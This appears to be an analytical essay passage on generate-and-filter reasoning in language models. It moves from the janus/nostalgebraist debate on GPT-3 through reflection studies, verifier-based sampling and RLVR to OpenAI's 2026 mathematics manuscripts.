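Five different numbers have 120 possible orders, so shuffling them at random would sort them correctly less than 1% of the time. GPT-3 clearly did better than that with all three prompts. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, and janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned the underlying pattern but failed to use it in other contexts. nostalgebraist suspected that the model had no sorting procedure, only compressed memories of programming tutorials with short example lists.

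Both explanations predict that code-like prompts will do better, but tests on longer lists would distinguish them. Tutorials rarely print a list of 40 numbers, so GPT-3 should fail badly there if it is averaging memories, but get worse more gradually if it is following a real procedure, as the chances for a slip add up. janus reported results only for five integers. Both writers agreed that GPT-3 had no stable set of skills it could use from any prompt, and janus expected this to change as models grew.

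### Small gains per token

janus's main argument for rapid progress was arithmetic. Suppose a task takes n tokens, the model produces an acceptable token with probability p each time, and a single unacceptable token ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. For a task of 100 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003% |
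| 99% | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% turns a tool that almost never works into one that works more than a third of the time, though it might look modest to someone who reads samples. janus and collaborators had seen a similar pattern in mathematics, where larger models were dramatically better at solving multi-step problems while their single-step accuracy rose more continuously.

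nostalgebraist had not considered the argument before and found it interesting, but he asked why ordinary writing, which also takes many steps, improves so smoothly. His answer was that most odd tokens are not fatal, and that even small models choose acceptable ones nearly all the time when the text is easy. The argument matters for tasks on which models are just passing through the range in the table.

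janus called the calculation a simplification, and both of its assumptions make a large difference. Errors may come in clusters. Imagine a model that misreads the task in one run out of ten and then gets every token wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average accuracy per token is 90%, and it finishes 90% of its tasks, not 0.003%.

Errors may also be repairable. If the model makes an error with probability e at each token and later repairs it with probability r, the chance of success becomes:

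(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

A model with 99% accuracy per token succeeds at a 100-token task 37% of the time. If it can go back and repair nine out of ten errors, it succeeds 90% of the time, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors. The formula ignores the tokens that repairs take and any new mistakes made during them.

### An essay with a human critic

janus had already been supplying the critic by hand. The essay "Language Ex Machina", which janus posted on LessWrong, is almost entirely the work of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. janus gave it a heading and the mark that opens a quotation, and from then on mostly chose among its continuations, with small interventions and edits. The program for doing this was Loom, which janus had built to display alternative continuations as a branching tree. In janus's usual way of working, the model writes anywhere from a few to a hundred continuations,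 janus picks one, and the next choice comes no more than a paragraph later.

This is nostalgebraist's larger algorithm with a person as one of its parts. The model can't go back, but janus can return to an earlier branch and discard everything after it. Picking one of five continuations also adds at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, so a hundred such choices add at most 232 bits. That helps explain how janus could write almost none of the words and still recognize most of the ideas as janus's own.

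The essay is full of invented quotations, including one from the physicist Richard Feynman, and most of its links don't work. One reader objected that curated babble is still babble, and that pruning can only work if the babble contains something worth finding. Others told janus that the essay was among the most profound things they had ever read. janus was selecting for certain ideas about language models, not for factual accuracy, and said so. The fake quotations therefore don't settle which side is right, but they do show that a critic removes only the faults it looks for. Because janus did the selecting, the essay doesn't show whether a model could have done it.

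### Retraction within one rollout

Three years later, nostalgebraist's *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* (2024) supplied the premise his argument had lacked, by explaining why language models so rarely take anything back. The texts a model trains on come from people with knowledge it lacks, so it learns to treat each statement as evidence about what will follow. A physics professor who calls some method the state of the art won't add two sentences later that Wikipedia contradicts this. When the model generates the text itself, any such statement that its own knowledge doesn't support is made up, but the model still treats it as evidence.

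He argued that tuning a model to be a helpful assistant makes this worse, because it pushes the model to write like an ideal expert, who has nothing to retract. Developers who want retractions therefore have to train for them.

A commenter replied that OpenAI's o1, a new model trained to reason at length before answering, already seemed to be making progress. In a sample OpenAI had published, o1 began a sentence that needed a fact it hadn't worked out yet, then broke off and derived the fact instead of inventing one.

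*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then described how such behavior can arise. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, rewarding it only for a correct final answer and the required format. The company gave it no examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often signal that the model is reconsidering something it has written.

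In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squared both sides twice and got a fourth-degree equation:

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Then the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", noted an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. This was a sensible place to stop, because squaring can introduce false solutions. The equation produced by squaring has four real roots, and only one of them, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, solves the original. But the new attempt begins by squaring both sides again, and the published excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show that going back helped.

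The example still contradicts step 4 of nostalgebraist's argument. Like GPT-3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero produces one token after another and deletes nothing, but it doesn't have to continue an argument just because it has started one. The example also casts doubt on the idea that every error is fatal. If a single bad token ruined a response, then at 99.9% accuracy per token, a response of 5,000 tokens would succeed less than 1% of the time, and longer responses would succeed even less often.

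nostalgebraist was right that ordinary text prediction had not been enough. Developers did have to train for something else, although in this case a reward for correct answers was sufficient and they did not need to reward retractions directly.

### How often the second look changes the answer

A model that writes "wait" may only be imitating a careful person. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* with 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every possible final answer in a rollout, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. In a sample of 100 rollouts, human checkers accepted 94% of the answers this other model had found.

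More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, while a good critic would do the opposite.

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. If 70% of first answers are right and reflection adds 3 percentage points, it fixes a net tenth of the wrong answers. That is still a small gain for up to half of the tokens.

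*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model reaches the correct answer, 49, and then repeatedly confirms it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) also reports systematic failures when models attempt an open-ended task, reflect on the attempt and try again.

But Kang and colleagues measured only what happens after a complete answer has appeared. In the DeepSeek example, the model broke off before it had an answer, so the retraction would count as part of the first try. On harder problems the first answer came later in the rollout, which leaves more room for corrections that the study didn't count. The study found that checking a finished answer seldom helps these models much, which doesn't show that they would do as well if they could never abandon a bad step before reaching an answer.

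A further experiment suggests that training on reflection helps mainly by improving a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on rollouts cut off at a set point, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, with the total amount of text held constant. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because the longer rollouts show several ways of solving the same problem. alkjash's readers similarly suggested that Babble learns from what passes Prune, though here the models also learned from the checking.

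### Whose predictions held

nostalgebraist's prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning in language models was wrong. GPT-6 Astra's results on the physics calculations are enough to show that. One could say that GPT-3 already had the ability in some faint form and that later training only made it reliable. But going from occasional success to near-perfect results on expert-level problems is the kind of change he expected not to see.

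His expectation that language models would work inside larger systems has held up better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used tools in the physics test. But the larger system doesn't have to contain a separate critic. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed a program to check its answers during training, but afterwards it could generate, evaluate and abandon lines of thought in a single stretch of text. He doubted that a transformer, the kind of network GPT uses, would develop such a procedure internally. He may have been partly right, since these models carry out much of the procedure in the text they write, where each step can build on the last.

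janus was closer to the truth about how much reasoning one rollout could contain, and about how quickly unreliable skills could become useful ones. janus had expected much of this to come from larger models, better prompts, fine-tuning and systems built around them. In DeepSeek's case the model stayed the same size throughout, and the large gain on the AIME came from rewarding correct answers.

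## What generating and filtering achieves in AI systems

alkjash's model relies on people being much better at recognizing a good idea than at producing one. The first post turns this into a joke about computer science, with NP as the god of Babble. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one might take far too long. For example, anyone can confirm on paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes much more work. On problems like this, a machine that guesses badly can make up for it by guessing often. Most wisdom doesn't come with such a quick check, and experiments with language models suggest that the check matters at least as much as the guesses.

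### Many tries and an imperfect check

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent. One rollout fails with probability 1 − p, and k rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is correct is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With 500 rollouts, it is over 99%. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can look very capable if something reliably picks out its rare successes.

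Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 100/595 ≈ 17% of the accepted answers are correct. If f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the formula is:

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. Sampling more produces more accepted answers, but 83% of them are still wrong. A stricter verifier (Prune) with f = 0.05% would raise the share of correct answers to 95%. A better generator (Babble) with p = 30% would raise it to 90%, even with the original lenient verifier.

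### Picking the right answer out of many

OpenAI researchers published results from a critic a month before nostalgebraist and janus debated whether GPT needed one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-3 model on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one that the second model rated highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

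With a smaller version of the system, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. This is worse than the fixed 17% in the example above, because a system that always takes the top-rated solution has more chances to pick an overrated one as the number of solutions grows.

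Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This seems to support alkjash's view that checking is easier. But they thought the verifier might be relying on fairly crude signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly. Spotting a sloppy solution is a different skill from confirming a good one.

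Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured generation and selection separately in *Large Language Monkeys*. They sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try. Each project's own tests checked the solutions automatically.

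MATH, a set of harder word problems, has no such tests. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The last column gives the best result from common ways to choose an answer, such as taking the most frequent one or asking a model to score the solutions.

| Solutions per problem | At least one is correct | The system picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
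| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The model produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the system discarded most of these correct answers. Voting selects the most common answer, so it can't select a correct one that appears once in a thousand tries.

Coverage can also overstate what a model understands. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer counted, and a model that makes many tries at a short numerical answer will sometimes get it by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but that was a much larger model on easier problems. On competitive programming, where luck rarely helps, none of the Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 tries, so pruning had no correct solutions to select.

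Even software tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct. False acceptances do more harm than these false rejections, which waste tries.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for false acceptances by taking programs that had passed a standard set of tests and running them through a much larger set of hidden tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. Some were so unreliable that, however many tries they were given, their accepted programs were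 right less often than a single unchecked try by GPT-4o.

False acceptances also became more common with more tries, which the formula above doesn't predict. The reason is that real problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. It stops at the first answer that the lenient verifier accepts:

| Maximum tries | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
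|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| No limit | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0% |

Almost all the easy problems are finished after a try or two. Later tries go to the hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model in this example should stop after one try. At the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing were free. When wrong answers were harmful enough, the best limit was zero tries.

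### Training the filter into the generator

The 2018 commenters who thought that Babble trains on whatever passes Prune were describing something close to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes successful solutions more likely and failed ones less likely. The aim is to maximize the average reward, which is the model's success rate on one try if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training can therefore raise that rate even if the model stops finding solutions it used to find once in 256 tries.

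Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, giving both the same number of tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

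Two invented problems show how both results can be true:

| Model | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, at least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is about three times as good for someone who asks once, but it has almost lost problem B.

Yue and colleagues went further, arguing that training adds no new reasoning. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, however, did enable it to solve new problems. In alkjash's terms, Prune made the model produce good thoughts sooner, but new thoughts had to come from another model's Babble. Other papers accepted this account, including *AGPO* (2026),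 which treats the main task as finding correct solutions more efficiently without losing the rarer ones.

The evidence for the crossover is weaker than it looked in the graphs. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) reanalyzed nine public models trained with RLVR and found that only one showed both a clear early lead and a clear later loss, and only narrowly. After a correction for testing several models, that one no longer met the standard either. One problem was that the length limit made training look better than it was, because base models often write longer solutions and unfinished solutions count as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 30.6% of its tries, compared with 12.2% for a trained version.

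With 1,060 fresh competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Yang found real crossovers in two small models but no clear loss in two larger ones. The losses were concentrated in a small share of problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. Even giving it the first few thousand tokens of a correct solution usually didn't help.

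alkjash's advice doesn't cover this fault. alkjash warned that an overly strict Prune silences a person, but these models were fluent and consistently wrong. If Babble is a walk through a network, training had strengthened a path to a dead end until the walk almost never went anywhere else.

RLVR may still add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries, and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Chance could explain some of these gains, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The base model would therefore also solve some of these problems if given another 256 tries. Better evidence comes from a training variant that updated the model only on the hardest problems, those with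 no success in eight rollouts. On difficult tests, the resulting model's success rate over 256 tries was higher than the base model's.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that reconciles the two sides. Under its assumptions, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if training harms performance on some of the hardest problems the base model can solve, but need not otherwise. Whether training narrows a model therefore depends on which problems it gets worse at, and this can vary between training runs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between keeping rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. The commenters' idea explains the second well but not the third, because a solution must appear at least once before a filter can reward it.

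Yue et al. and Yang both worked with open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so their results can't show how much new reasoning the same kind of training adds in the largest systems.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 major open problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind of result to find by trying many candidates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that most of the problems took a single prompt each.

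A single prompt can start thousands of attempts, so a proof that a model returns after one prompt may not have come from a single attempt. Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of computing per result, which could be enough for one very long line of thought or for many shorter ones that the system compares. They note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one shot or by repeatedly writing and checking.

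The number of failures is partly known, because more than 90% of the problems led to no published result, but it is unknown how those failures ended. The model may have recognized that it was stuck, which would mean that it judges its own work well. Or it may have written thousands of convincing false proofs that a filter outside the model rejected. "Babble and Prune" describes both kinds of system equally well.

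Computer-checked proofs could serve as the filter, but the checking may have happened only after the search. Lean is a programming language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and Leech and colleagues count 42% of the results as having complete Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of ten results for which Lean came last. The model found the arguments for about $2,000 in tokens in total, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. If the October system worked in the same order, Lean confirmed proofs that the model had already found in ordinary mathematical language, and the search needed another way to tell good arguments from bad.

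Without Lean, checking can be the harder part. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported that the company first counted six as solved and then took one back. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error in one paper on which the other two depended. Three out of 722 is very few, but a human expert may need days to read a proof that the model produced in three hours. When that happens, alkjash's assumption that checking is the easy part no longer holds for the expert.

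### Tasks without a good check

After an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company said it had new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* questioned whether mathematical proofs count as hard to verify. A written proof is harder to check than a numerical answer, but experts usually agree in the end on whether it works, while they may never agree on whether an essay is wise.

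An old exchange about GPT-3 shows how a filter can fail even on a small task of this kind. A LessWrong user had the model write three taglines for an ice cream shop and then judge them. When GPT-3 rated them separately, it gave them all sixes and sevens out of ten. When the user asked for the best of the three, it chose "A scoop of happiness" the first time and "The best ice cream in town!" the second. On a third attempt, it criticized "The best ice cream in town!" as generic, recommended something more specific, and gave the same tagline as an example. Current models are far better judges than GPT-3, but there is still no automatic test for a tagline as there is for code, so generating a thousand more would only make choosing one take longer.

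*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The experiments above suggest one reason why such a gap would widen. A reliable check selects good answers when someone uses the model and provides rewards when a company trains it, and open-ended work gets less of both. The gap could still narrow if models become good enough at judging open-ended work to provide that check, but their mistakes would then limit the results, just as weak software tests do.

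Questions of fact have definite answers that anyone can check with a reference book, but a model without one can't check them. If it hasn't learned the year of a battle, it usually can't identify the right year among its guesses either, so checking an answer is no easier than producing one. In that case, the useful filter is one that rejects every guess and returns "I don't know."

Such a filter can be too strict and make a model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. A filter that is too loose can do harm by letting wrong answers through. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first model guesses wrongly 60% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and both admit that they don't know the rest. The first gives 18 wrong answers and the second about one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good,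 the first model's 18 wrong answers cancel out the benefit of all 70 right ones.
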